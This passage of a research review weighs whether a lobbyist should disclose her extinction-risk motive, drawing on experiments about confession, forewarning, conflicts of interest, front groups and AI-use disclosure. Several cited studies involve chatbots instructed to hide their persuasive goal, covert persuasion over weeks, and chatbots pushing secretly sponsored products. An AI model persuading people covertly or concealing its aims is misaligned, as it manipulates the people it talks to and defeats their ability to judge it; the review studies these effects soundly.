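| Wallace, giving both explanations | 5.58 | 5.69 |

Confessing raised Wallace's trustworthiness by about a point, and explaining the confession raised it by almost another point. Giving both explanations did not raise it further. The committee's announcement and his unexplained confession did not differ significantly in credibility.

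The pooled results were weaker. Confessing still raised trustworthiness, and adding an explanation raised it further. The paper reports an r of .13 for each and concludes that an explanation roughly doubled the benefit. But the test statistics are far apart (t = 6.97 for confessing and 3.61 for explaining), so the second r is probably a mistake. The explanation seems to have increased the benefit by about half. If the groups were about the same size, d was roughly 0.5 for confessing and 0.3 for explaining. Explaining also made the transgressor seem slightly more credible, but no more expert.

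These gains are still useful, since disclosure takes only a couple of sentences. The adviser could tell the legislator that extinction is her main concern, and that she is raising it because he ought to know why she cares about the bill before he decides. Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021) found that specific confessions helped a speaker's reputation more than vague ones, which suggests that she should say what she believes and how likely she thinks it is, rather than allude to "longer-term risks."

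Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested only explanations that flattered the speaker. They doubt that speakers would benefit from explaining that they are confessing because an employee threatened to tell. Similarly, an adviser who says she is disclosing her motive because a journalist has found her essays would probably get little credit.

### Attempts that found no benefit

Kotowski ran one of the more thorough tests and got largely null results. He gave 180 students three short stories, one about a legal matter, one about a man or woman applying for a bank teller job after being fired for stealing, and one about dating. Some students read nothing damaging, some read a version in which another person revealed the damaging fact, and the rest read one of four versions in which the speaker revealed it. The students rated the speaker's credibility from 1 to 7 and persuasiveness from 1 to 100.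 The middle column below averages the ratings for those four versions.

| Story and rating | Nobody reveals it | Speaker reveals it | Someone else reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, credibility | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.71 |
| Job, credibility | 4.66 | 3.87 | 3.44 |
| Dating, credibility | 4.76 | 4.95 | 4.56 |
| Legal, persuasiveness | 47.8 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Job, persuasiveness | 66.7 | 44.2 | 53.2 |
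| Dating, persuasiveness | 58.9 | 57.9 | 50.3 |

Only one comparison between confession and exposure was significant. An applicant who admitted the theft and then disputed it seemed more credible than one whom somebody else exposed, as long as readers didn't know that anyone else could have revealed the theft.

Kotowski suspected that his students hadn't been paying much attention. The questionnaire was 25 pages long, some students complained about it, and 33 left many items blank.

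The credibility ratings look more favorable to confession than the significance tests suggest. In all three stories, every version of the confession scored higher than exposure, by an average d of about 0.4. With 30 students in each group, a study would detect an effect of that size less than half the time. The ratings aren't independent, because the same students read all three stories, but they are close to what Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found. Persuasiveness shows no such pattern, and the applicant who confessed was less persuasive than the one who was exposed. Confessing may therefore help a speaker's credibility more than her persuasiveness.

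Other null results are harder to interpret. Struthers and McMinn had 120 students read about a man with a conviction for assault. The students' overall impression of him was about the same whether he revealed the conviction, the narrator did or nobody did. Some students doubted that he was real. In *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction*, Kathrine Williams (2011) had each of 120 participants work on a puzzle in person with a partner who was secretly part of the study. In some sessions, the partner then came across her own mug shot in a magazine and admitted to a drunk-driving crash. In others, the experimenter recognized the photo and blurted out what the partner had done. The results mostly contradicted Williams's hypotheses, which she thought might be due to poor execution and unreliable measures.

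Struthers and McMinn also mention two unpublished studies in which people learned that a potential date was a recovering alcoholic or had HIV. Neither study found a significant advantage to hearing this from the potential date.

Many of the null results come from theses or a student journal, while most of the positive results come from professional journals. The null studies may have been weaker, or journals may be more likely to publish positive results, in which case the published record exaggerates the benefit. A small positive study such as the AescuMed experiment deserves as much suspicion as a small null one.

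### When the fact never comes out

Neither Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues nor Fennis and Stroebe included a "no thunder" group, in which nothing damaging comes out. In most of the experiments that did, silence worked best. Kotowski reviewed mock trials and political scenarios and found that speakers were most persuasive when nothing damaging came out, less so when they revealed it themselves, and least when somebody else did. In his job applicant scenario, admitting a theft lowered credibility by about 0.8 points and being exposed lowered it by 1.2, so speaking first avoided only a third of the damage.

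Sometimes a confession does much less damage. Fennis and Stroebe describe an unpublished 1992 study by Baldwin about a politician running for reelection after a scandal. When he revealed the scandal himself, participants liked him almost as much, and were almost as willing to vote for him, as if there had been no scandal. In another unpublished experiment, by Zablocki (1996), a woman working for the researchers asked men on a date. Kotowski reports that 60 percent accepted when they knew nothing damaging about her, 70 percent when she told them that she had a sexually transmitted disease, and 50 percent when they found out another way. The sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that confessing can work better than saying nothing.

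Unlike the students in the land negotiation, who learned what had been left out when they opened the envelope, nobody in the "no thunder" groups later learned what the speaker had omitted. The results suggest that the adviser would often do better if the legislator never found out, but they don't account for the risk that he will.

### A motive is not a transgression

Wallace had broken a rule and the job applicant had stolen from an employer, but the adviser has done nothing wrong by worrying about extinction. Some legislators will find the worry odd, and others will share it or admire her for it. Confessing a fact can't soften the damage much when the fact does little damage, so whether she reveals her worry or someone else exposes it could matter less than it did for Wallace.

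There is also reason to expect a larger gap in the legislator's case. In most of these experiments, participants learn about the speaker and the damaging fact at almost the same time, and exposure leaves it unclear whether he was hiding the fact or planning to disclose it himself. The legislator would remember half an hour in which the adviser talked about hospitals and never mentioned extinction. Wallace's campaign against corruption gave students something similar to hold against him, but he hadn't met with them in person and given a different reason for wanting their support.

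The experiments are perhaps a better guide for an adviser who regrets giving the cyberattack pitch. The lobbyist may reveal her motive before she does. The studies generally favor telling the legislator first and explaining why she is telling him. She can be less confident that this will work if he thinks the omission was dishonest, since Beldad and his colleagues found that confession worked better for faulty products than for moral failings.

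## Experiments on announcing an intent to persuade

An adviser who hasn't met the legislator yet needs to know what she would lose by stating a motive that he might never learn otherwise. Forewarning experiments measure what a speaker loses by disclosing, but their warnings usually reveal only that the speaker wants to change people's minds, which the legislator already knows. In experiments on conflicts of interest, people also learn the speaker's motive, although it is mostly a selfish one.

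### Warnings before a message

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined several decades of forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses. Participants learned that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. High school students, for instance, might learn that a speaker was going to argue for limits on teenage driving. Researchers measured opinions between the warning and the message in some experiments, and after the message in others. In the table below, a positive number means that the warned group was closer to the speaker's position.

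| When researchers measured opinions | Comparison group | Studies | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | No warning | 20 | +0.37 |
| After the message | Same message, no warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message | No warning and no message | 7 | +0.21 |

The middle row shows how much a warning reduced persuasion. All but one of the 17 studies found that warned people were less persuaded or no more persuaded than unwarned people. Benoit (1998) reached nearly the same estimate from 12 studies, with an average r of .18, or a d of about 0.37.

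The last row suggests that a warned audience still moves toward the speaker, but less far. However, when Wood and Quinn allowed for differences among the seven studies in that row, they could no longer rule out an effect of zero. The two figures also come from different sets of studies. Had they come from the same experiments, they would imply that a warning removes roughly two-thirds of a message's effect.

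The first row is odder because people moved toward a position before hearing any argument for it. Wood and Quinn think these people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. Consistent with this, people shifted a good deal when they expected to hear from an expert (d = 0.71) and not at all when they expected to hear from a peer. The shift also nearly vanished when the researchers said they had canceled the message. This agreement is of little use to the adviser because it doesn't seem to last beyond the speech.

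Warnings made people resist when a topic affected them directly. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants. In four of them, college students read about a university policy, such as new exams for seniors, that would take effect either soon or years later. After the message, warnings greatly reduced agreement among people with something at stake (d = −0.92) and had no effect on the others (d = −0.01). In three further experiments that measured opinions before the message, warned people with a stake had already moved away from the speaker's position.

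Warnings seem to increase resistance because people who care about a topic use them to prepare counterarguments. Warnings had no significant effect when researchers gave people a distracting task before the message. They had a larger effect when people wrote down their thoughts before the message, and on topics that mattered to people, a wait of 2 to 10 minutes also increased resistance. Reactance, or resentment at a threat to one's freedom, explains less. If it were the main cause, a warning that someone intended to persuade people should have produced more resistance than a warning that named only the speaker's position, but the two produced about the same amount (d = −0.45 and −0.42).

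A legislator who has to vote on the reporting law has more at stake than most of these participants, so a warning could in principle hurt the adviser's case a lot. But he already expects to be lobbied, whereas researchers typically kept the unwarned groups from suspecting anything, so telling him that she hopes to change his mind should have little effect. Telling him that extinction is her main worry gives him something new to argue against, and he will have more time to do so if she emails it a week before the meeting than if she opens the meeting with it.

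These results also apply only to listeners who disagree. In four studies, warning participants about a message that supported their existing views had no significant effect on their opinions before they received it. A legislator who already leans toward the bill may have no reason to prepare a defense.

Wood and Quinn left out studies that measured only how much people liked the speaker, because they were interested in opinions on the topic. Their figures therefore measure the loss of persuasion and may not apply to trust.

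### A chatbot that reveals its instructions

The chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions and also asked people what they thought of the chatbot and the campaign behind it. Each participant discussed one of 60 British policy proposals. The researchers picked proposals on which AI had been especially persuasive in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The chatbot argued for the proposal with facts and evidence, and it worked the same way for everyone. Only the disclosure varied:

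- One group saw no disclosure.
- A second group saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, explaining that they were talking to an AI.
- A third group saw the same card with more on it. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, explained that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and added that it had instructions not to tell them so. It then quoted those instructions.

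The full disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, from 12.6 points to 6.3, and the reduction showed up on all 60 issues. With only the AI label, opinions moved 13.1 points.

The AI label apparently made no difference because people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. At least 98 percent of every group knew, and almost a third of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. An adviser who tells the legislator she has come to persuade him is in much the same position as the labeled chatbot, since he presumably knows that already. If she tells him that extinction is her main concern, she is closer to the chatbot with the full disclosure, unless he had already guessed.

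The next table shows how people judged the conversation and the campaign. The figures are the researchers' estimates for someone who began neutral on the proposal. All scales run from 1 to 7 except warmth, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Judgment | No disclosure | AI label | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was trying to persuade them | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Argued back in their heads | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
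| Felt that it tried to manipulate them | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Warmth toward the chatbot | 63 | 64 | 59 |
| Campaign's methods are acceptable | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Campaign deserves a penalty | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The penalty scale comes closest here to measuring trust. One of its four statements is that an organization using this approach is untrustworthy.

Measured in standard deviations, the full disclosure harmed persuasion and the campaign's ratings by similar amounts. It reduced persuasion by a d of 0.25 and changed the two ratings of the campaign by 0.24 and 0.28. The loss of persuasion sounds much worse in raw terms because the chatbot's influence was halved, while the ratings changed by only a few tenths of a point.

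People reacted mildly to the attempted concealment. Even after reading that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal, they rated the campaign's methods slightly above the midpoint for acceptability. Their average agreement with the statement "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" was only 2.0 out of 7, up from about 1.8, and they were barely angrier than the other groups. Perhaps they didn't feel deceived because they learned about the plan before it could influence them, which wouldn't be true of a legislator who reads the adviser's essay after the meeting.

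The card revealed both the campaign's goal and its plan to conceal that goal, so stating the goal openly might have hurt the campaign less. But the campaign's motive was ordinary, since it only wanted support for a policy. If the legislator finds extinction far-fetched, candor could hurt the adviser more than this experiment suggests.

The disclosure might also have had a stronger effect if everyone had absorbed it. About a fifth of the people who saw the full version didn't recall it correctly afterward. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it, compared with 6.7 points for the whole group. The larger estimate may be more relevant to AI safety advocacy, because a legislator would probably notice the word "extinction."

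### Arguing back against accurate facts

People in the full-disclosure group stayed engaged in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. In the full-disclosure group, 15.5 percent used an explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced," compared with 7.1 percent in the no-disclosure group. This fits Wood and Quinn's explanation that a warning prompts people to argue back.

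DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) saw the same behavior when the warning concerned the speaker's bias. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic policy with ChatGPT, choosing a topic each person held a mistaken belief about. The chatbot was 28 percent less persuasive for people who first read a short message saying it was biased against their political party than for people who read a neutral message. Those who read the warning also pushed back more and were less receptive. The warning came from someone other than the speaker, as it would if the rival lobbyist reached the legislator before the adviser did.

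An automated fact-check by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rated about 96 percent of the chatbot's claims accurate, with little difference among the three groups. So people who knew the chatbot's purpose gave less weight to claims that were apparently just as accurate. The adviser's stories about hospital break-ins could become less persuasive in the same way, even though they are true.

A speaker who wants something can't avoid this by claiming only to inform. But it is possible to change minds without trying to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. When researchers removed its instruction to persuade but let it keep offering facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. When they stopped it from using facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. An adviser with good evidence can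 therefore offer something that doesn't depend on hiding her aims, although she can expect the legislator to check it more closely once he knows them.

All of these speakers were machines, and people may be less forgiving of a machine that tries to persuade them, or may not care that it is trying. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them. Some imagined a human campaigner who used persuasion techniques and adapted the arguments to their replies, and others imagined a chatbot that did the same. The researchers report a penalty for persuasion as well as one for AI, so a human who openly sets out to persuade is probably penalized too. But the participants were judging a description rather than a campaigner they had met and might have liked.

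### Covert and open persuasion over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found a much larger gap in the opposite direction in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

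Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to moving 1 person in 100 and 21 people in 100, respectively.

Openness may not explain this gap, because the two groups differed in other ways. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when a user brought up economic policy, which many people may rarely have done, whereas the researchers assigned people in the open group to discuss it. The researchers may also have measured opinions sooner after the open conversation than after most of the covert arguments, and the effect of a conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. That fading is too small to explain a tenfold gap, so the difference in how much persuasion each group received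 probably matters most.

Covert persuasion can work well when the conversation is about the decision itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. None of them knew that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbot's persuasion strongly affected which books people picked. The adviser's half-hour meeting with the legislator is more like this than like eight weeks of small talk, since they would spend all of it on her bill.

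To isolate the effect of openness, researchers have to give everyone the same conversation and tell only some people its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did roughly that and found that openness reduced persuasion.

Velez and his colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate how dangerous persuasive chatbots are, because in real life a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an openly persuasive conversation. The adviser can't make a legislator do so either. If she mentions extinction when she asks for a meeting, he may decline, and she would lose the chance to make the cyberattack argument. Forewarning experiments obscure this risk because researchers pay people to stay. In the British experiment, only five of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit while it was on the screen. She can avoid some of the risk by waiting until the meeting starts to mention extinction, which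 is still candid as long as she does it before anyone else reveals her motive.

### Admitting a personal stake

In experiments on conflicts of interest, an adviser admits a personal motive for her recommendation. Unlike most forewarning experiments, these measure trust directly. They also include people who never learn of the conflict, so they show how much trust the adviser loses by disclosing it rather than successfully hiding it.

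Psychologists had 785 people imagine they were patients and listen to a recording of a doctor. He recommended either a colonoscopy earlier than medical guidelines called for or an operation at a distant surgery center instead of a nearby hospital. He would make money if they agreed. Some people heard nothing about this, some heard it from the doctor, some heard it from the doctor and also learned that the law required him to disclose it, and some read it on a sheet the receptionist gave them before the appointment. They then answered questions on scales from 1 to 5.

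| Who disclosed the payment | Trust in the doctor | Worry that refusing would seem like an accusation | Likelihood of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.91 | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| Doctor | 3.41 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Doctor, as the law required | 3.47 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Clinic, in writing | 3.32 | 2.54 | 2.89 |

When the doctor disclosed the payment himself, trust fell by half a point (d = 0.60). The chatbot's campaign lost less trust, perhaps because patients expect a doctor to put them first and expect very little of a political campaign. People gave the doctor no measurable credit for honesty, trusting him about as much when the law required the disclosure as when it seemed voluntary.

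The disclosure also put pressure on patients to follow the advice, because turning it down after learning about the payment can look like calling the doctor corrupt. The researchers call this worry insinuation anxiety. In the recorded scenarios, it did not outweigh the loss of trust, so people became less willing to follow the advice or, in a smaller experiment, stayed about as willing as before.

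The pressure to comply was stronger in person. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man working for the researchers asked passengers to fill out a short survey. As payment, they could take $5 in cash or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average payout of $4.72. Eight percent chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20 percent did when he recommended it. When he also admitted that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did, even though they trusted him less than passengers who heard only the recommendation did. Almost all of the increase came from women, 47 percent of whom chose the lottery after hearing about the bonus, compared with 15 percent of those who heard only the recommendation. The groups were small, and some passengers may have wanted to help him earn his bonus.

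An adviser shouldn't count on this happening in a legislator's office. Legislators turn lobbyists down all the time, and a legislator can refuse to act on an adviser's fear of extinction without implying that she is corrupt. Even if he gave in, she would be wrong to take his vote as a sign of trust.

The loss of trust is more likely to carry over, though probably in a weaker form, because the doctor's payment gave him a reason to recommend something that might be bad for the patient, while the adviser's fear of extinction gives her a reason to want a law that she thinks would protect everyone, including the legislator. But people didn't react only to money. In another experiment, 485 university alumni heard a doctor recommend a clinical trial. When he explained that he needed more participants to publish the results in a top journal, trust fell from 3.63 to about 3.2, and it made little difference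 whether he described their help as useful or as tremendously important to his career.

Some of the alumni instead heard the doctor say that he had nothing to gain from their joining the trial. Their trust was higher, at 3.86. An adviser who has decided to keep quiet may therefore be tempted to add that she has no agenda beyond stopping cyberattacks, since this could win her more trust. That statement would be false, and the lobbyist who finds her essay could quote it to the legislator.

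Patients who read about the payment on the clinic's sheet trusted the doctor about as little as those who heard about it from him (3.32 and 3.41). The payment itself seems to have caused most of the loss of trust, whoever revealed it. But the sheet came from the doctor's own clinic and reached patients before the appointment, so they had no particular reason to think he had been hiding anything. To find out whether hiding a motive reduces trust further, researchers have to let participants learn of the motive only after the speaker has left it out.

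## Experiments that compare stated and exposed motives

In several experiments, people learn something that a company, a campaign or a colleague had left out. Most of these experiments concern profit, sponsorship or the use of AI, but they are still the best available evidence on whether the legislator would hold the adviser's silence against her, or only the motive behind it.

### The inconsistency hypothesis

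Companies that support good causes usually hope to gain something, and earlier research suggested that customers think less of a company when they notice this. In 2003 the marketing professors Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier proposed a narrower explanation, that customers accept that a company benefits but resent it for claiming to act purely for the public when they can see it has another motive. If this inconsistency hypothesis is right, a company can avoid the damage by admitting what it stands to gain.

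*Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes an experiment in which 160 students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, athletic apparel or health insurance. The software company, for instance, was fighting computer illiteracy by paying its employees to work as tutors. In one version, it said only that it hoped to relieve a major social problem. In another, it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software. The students said why they thought the company had started the program, then rated the company on a seven-point scale for qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

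Forehand and Grier also varied how obvious the self-interest was. A close fit between a company's business and its cause makes the benefit easier to see, as Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, explain. The results followed this pattern:

| | Company claims only to serve the public | Company admits it will also profit |
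|---|---|---|
| Self-interest is obvious | Lowest ratings | No penalty |
| Students haven't noticed any self-interest | Better than admitting it | Worse than keeping quiet |

The top row separates the effect of a motive from the effect of concealing it more cleanly than the stealing-thunder experiments do. Students in both cells could see that the company would gain, so the difference in their ratings must come from what the company said about itself. The bottom row shows that the motive itself also lowered ratings, since students who hadn't spotted it rated the company lower when it pointed the motive out.

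For the adviser, the bottom row compares candor with undetected concealment, and concealment does better. The top row roughly approximates exposure. Nobody revealed the company's motive to the students, who worked it out for themselves, as the legislator might if the adviser's business card named a group known for its warnings about extinction. He would then be in the same position as the top-row students before she spoke, and candor should do her little harm. Coppock similarly concludes that a company's candor matters more when its customers are likely to be skeptical.

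The penalty for inconsistency was largest when students had to explain the company's behavior before rating it. Most people don't stop to ask why someone is telling them about hospital break-ins. The legislator would ask after reading the rival lobbyist's email, which would also give him the answer.

### Later tests with companies

Later studies have given the idea mixed support. De Vries and colleagues (2015) ran three small experiments in the Netherlands about a fictional oil company investing in carbon capture and storage. The company said it was investing either for the environment or for profit. People suspected far more greenwashing, meaning that the company was making itself look greener than it was, when it claimed the environmental motive (d = 0.98 to 1.43). In one experiment, a third group read no motive, and they were also more suspicious than people who read about profit. This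 suggests that an adviser who doesn't say why she came might not avoid suspicion.

The three experiments had only 157 participants combined, and effects that large deserve doubt. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated one of them as part of a study with 516 participants in Norway, and added a construction company and a statement that gave both motives. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

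| Stated motive | Suspected greenwashing, oil | Suspected greenwashing, construction | Attitude, oil | Attitude, construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 4.30 | 4.32 | 4.51 | 4.58 |
| Profit | 4.41 | 4.40 | 4.12 | 3.90 |
| Both | 4.22 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.32 |

The effect that de Vries and colleagues reported did not replicate. For the oil company, the 95 percent confidence interval extended only to d = 0.21 in the direction they had reported. People liked both companies less when the companies gave only a profit motive, but attitudes did not differ significantly between companies that claimed only an environmental motive and companies that admitted to both.

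This weakens the inconsistency hypothesis. An oil company's profit motive is very obvious, so Forehand and Grier's account implies that people should have punished the purely environmental claim and rewarded the company that admitted to both motives, but they did neither. Løhre and colleagues suggest that Norwegians may accept either motive from an oil company because oil has been so important to their economy, and that corporate environmental programs have become more common since the 2010 Dutch study. Løhre and colleagues' participants were also mostly young, and business students had recruited them from among their friends.

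The result is still mildly encouraging for candor. Admitting a second motive did these companies little or no harm, and an adviser who says that she worries about hospital break-ins, and even more about extinction, is also giving two motives.

Across three experiments by Yoon and colleagues, a company whose motives for donating seemed insincere ended up with a worse image than if it had given nothing. The researchers invented Zenet, a Belgian cigarette maker that donated to either cancer charities or environmental ones. In the first experiment, 128 students read about the donations in a company advertisement, in a report by an independent monitor, or not at all. Donating to cancer charities hurt the company, particularly when students learned of the gift from the company's own advertisement.

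Zenet's customers doubted its motives without anyone exposing them, because a cigarette maker's concern about cancer is hard to believe. An adviser's concern about cyberattacks is easier to believe, but it would become less believable if the legislator learned that everything else the adviser has written is about extinction. Yoon and colleagues found that a company could prevent the backlash by spending more on the cause than on advertising its generosity. By the same logic, an adviser who has spent years on hospital security would lose less trust if her other motive were discovered than one who took up the subject a week before the meeting.

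Matthew Amengual and Evan Apfelbaum found that when managers asked employees to change how they work, admitting that the change would help the organization's bottom line motivated people more than citing environmental ideals that didn't seem genuine, according to Boston University. The finding concerns ideals that seemed false, so it isn't an argument against giving a public-spirited reason that the speaker really holds.

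### Front groups before and after exposure

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed the same people from before a misleading campaign until after its exposure. They used three real organizations that campaigned against government efforts to achieve the aims their names suggested. For example, the National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. The other two were Citizens for Better Medicare, sponsored in part by Merck, and Keep America Beautiful, sponsored in part by Pepsi-Cola.

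The study took four weeks in April, with one step a week, and 204 students from three midwestern universities completed it:

- In the first week, students gave their opinion on government action on the issue and rated one front group and its sponsor. They didn't know that the two had any connection.
- In the second week, 116 of them read a general warning about groups that use misleading names. The other 88 read an unrelated editorial.
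- In the third week, everyone read a press release from the front group and gave new ratings.
- In the fourth week, everyone read a news story that revealed the group's sponsor and its real aims, then rated everything a final time.

All ratings run from 1 to 7. The credibility scale includes an item on trustworthiness, and the reputation scale includes one on honesty. The image scale mostly covers competence, innovation and good management.

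| What students rated | Before the campaign | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Front group's image | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.31 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Sponsor's image | 5.25 | 5.36 | 5.19 |
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |

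The press release made students less supportive of government action and improved their opinion of the front group. After the exposure, the front groups' credibility and reputation fell to about 0.6 standard deviations below where they had started, and the sponsors' fell to about 0.45 below. (These figures come from the averages in the table, because the effect sizes printed in the paper don't match its test statistics.) Image fell back only to about its original level, so students seem to have concluded that the groups were dishonest but not that they were incompetent.

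We can't tell from this design whether the fall below the starting point was a penalty for concealment, because everybody read the exposure and nobody learned who the sponsor was at the start. A student who knew from the first week that Exxon-Mobil helped pay for the National Wetlands Coalition might have rated it just as low. The news story also revealed that the groups were working against the goals their names implied, which is much worse than leaving a motive unmentioned. For the legislator to feel similarly deceived, he would have to learn that the adviser was secretly trying to defeat the reporting law, which she actually wants.

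Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure completely undid the campaigns' effect on opinion, but their figures suggest that this was true mainly of students who had read the warning. Those students' support for government action fell from 5.62 to 5.45 after the press release, then rose to 5.70 after the exposure. Among students who had read no warning, support fell from 5.51 to 5.13 and recovered only to 5.27. They regained a little over a third of the lost support, even though they now knew who was behind the press release. The researchers didn't test this recovery separately, so it could be partly chance. If it is real, the adviser's bill may survive damage to her reputation, because a legislator who no longer trusts her could still believe what she told him about hospitals.

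Students who had read a warning about deceptive organizations only a week earlier rated the National Wetlands Coalition and the other front groups about as highly as other students did, perhaps because they didn't recognize them as examples. A legislator who has heard in general terms that advocacy groups hide their motives may likewise fail to suspect a pleasant advocate who visits his office.

### A foundation with tobacco money

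*The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (2024) measured how people's ratings of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World changed when they learned who funded it. The foundation describes itself as independent. The tobacco company Philip Morris International launched it in 2017 and pledged about $1 billion to it. Researchers recruited 1,580 British adults and analyzed answers from the 1,337 who had an opinion on every question. Each participant read about the scientific work of the company, the foundation or Cancer Research UK, a charity with no tobacco money, in words from that organization's own website. Those who read about the foundation rated it before and after the researchers told them who funded it.

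Average trust was 5.79 for Cancer Research UK, 5.04 for the foundation before the revelation and 4.66 for Philip Morris International. Hiding the money behind a foundation therefore raised trust by about 0.4 points. After the revelation, people had less trust in the honesty of the foundation's scientists, in their findings and in how the foundation would use those findings. They thought the scientists were just as competent as before, much as Pfau's students had thought of the front groups.

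These declines were small. The test statistics imply that each was about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual changes, and d is probably no bigger than that, because the same people answered the same questions twice within minutes. By a rough calculation, the foundation would have ended up about as trusted as Philip Morris, or slightly more. If so, people trusted the foundation less because of its connection with tobacco, and its silence about that connection reduced their trust little or no further.

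Two things may explain why exposure did so much less harm here than it did to the front groups. As far as participants learned, the foundation wasn't secretly working against its stated goal. The researchers also presented the funding as a plain fact, without saying that the foundation had left it out of its description, so participants may have assumed that it came up second because of how the questionnaire was built. A rival lobbyist emailing about the adviser's essay would instead say that she had hidden it.

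People with more conservative views trusted Philip Morris more (r = .33) and lost less trust in the foundation when they learned about the money (r = −.21). People who don't object to a motive have less reason to object when it is exposed. A legislator who already takes extinction seriously might not be bothered by the essay, or might wonder why the adviser was so reluctant to mention it.

### People who used AI and didn't say so

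In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments. They compared silence, disclosure and exposure, but people were concealing their use of AI at work, rather than a motive. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports more than 5,000 participants. The participants judged people such as professors, job applicants and graphic designers, as well as organizations such as investment funds.

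Participants consistently trusted people who disclosed their use of AI less than those who said nothing. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted designers 20 percent less. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI. Schilke called this "the worst possible outcome" for trust. In an article from the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that being upfront may be the better policy in the end.

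Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference, as with the doctor who admitted that he would profit from his own advice. Trust also fell whether or not participants already knew that AI was involved, which is hard to reconcile with Forehand and Grier's finding that companies lost nothing by admitting a motive that students could already see.

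Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that disclosing AI use makes someone's work look less legitimate, because people expect writing and creative work to involve human effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, cites a consistent finding that when a label disclosed a writer's use of AI, readers thought the text was as good as before but that its author was less qualified and had made less effort.

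The penalty may depend on what people assume about someone who says nothing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues on summaries of scientific papers. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the summaries. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the summaries seem more trustworthy. A legislator who already suspects the adviser's motive might likewise trust the adviser more after a disclosure.

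The length of a disclosure could matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles that AI had helped produce. A one-line disclosure didn't reduce trust, but a full paragraph did, and it also made people less willing to subscribe, even though it said a journalist had reviewed the article. Both versions led readers to check the article's sources more often. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version. With so few people this is only a hint, but it suggests that the adviser could state her main worry in a sentence and save the details for questions.

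### Which outcomes each study includes

| Study | People who never learn | People who learn at the start | People who learn later | What was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand and Grier | Yes | Yes | No, though some work it out | A profit motive |
| Pfau and colleagues | Only until the fourth week | No | Yes | A sponsor and its real aims |
| Tobacco survey | Only until the second rating | Only for the company itself | Yes | A sponsor |
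| Schilke and Reimann | Yes | Yes | Yes | The use of AI |

Only Schilke and Reimann compared all three outcomes, and they studied a method rather than a motive. A method can affect the quality of the work. A client who pays a designer for original drawings may feel that she got less than she paid for if software made them. The adviser's motive doesn't change what is in the reporting law, though knowing it helps the legislator predict what she will ask him for next.

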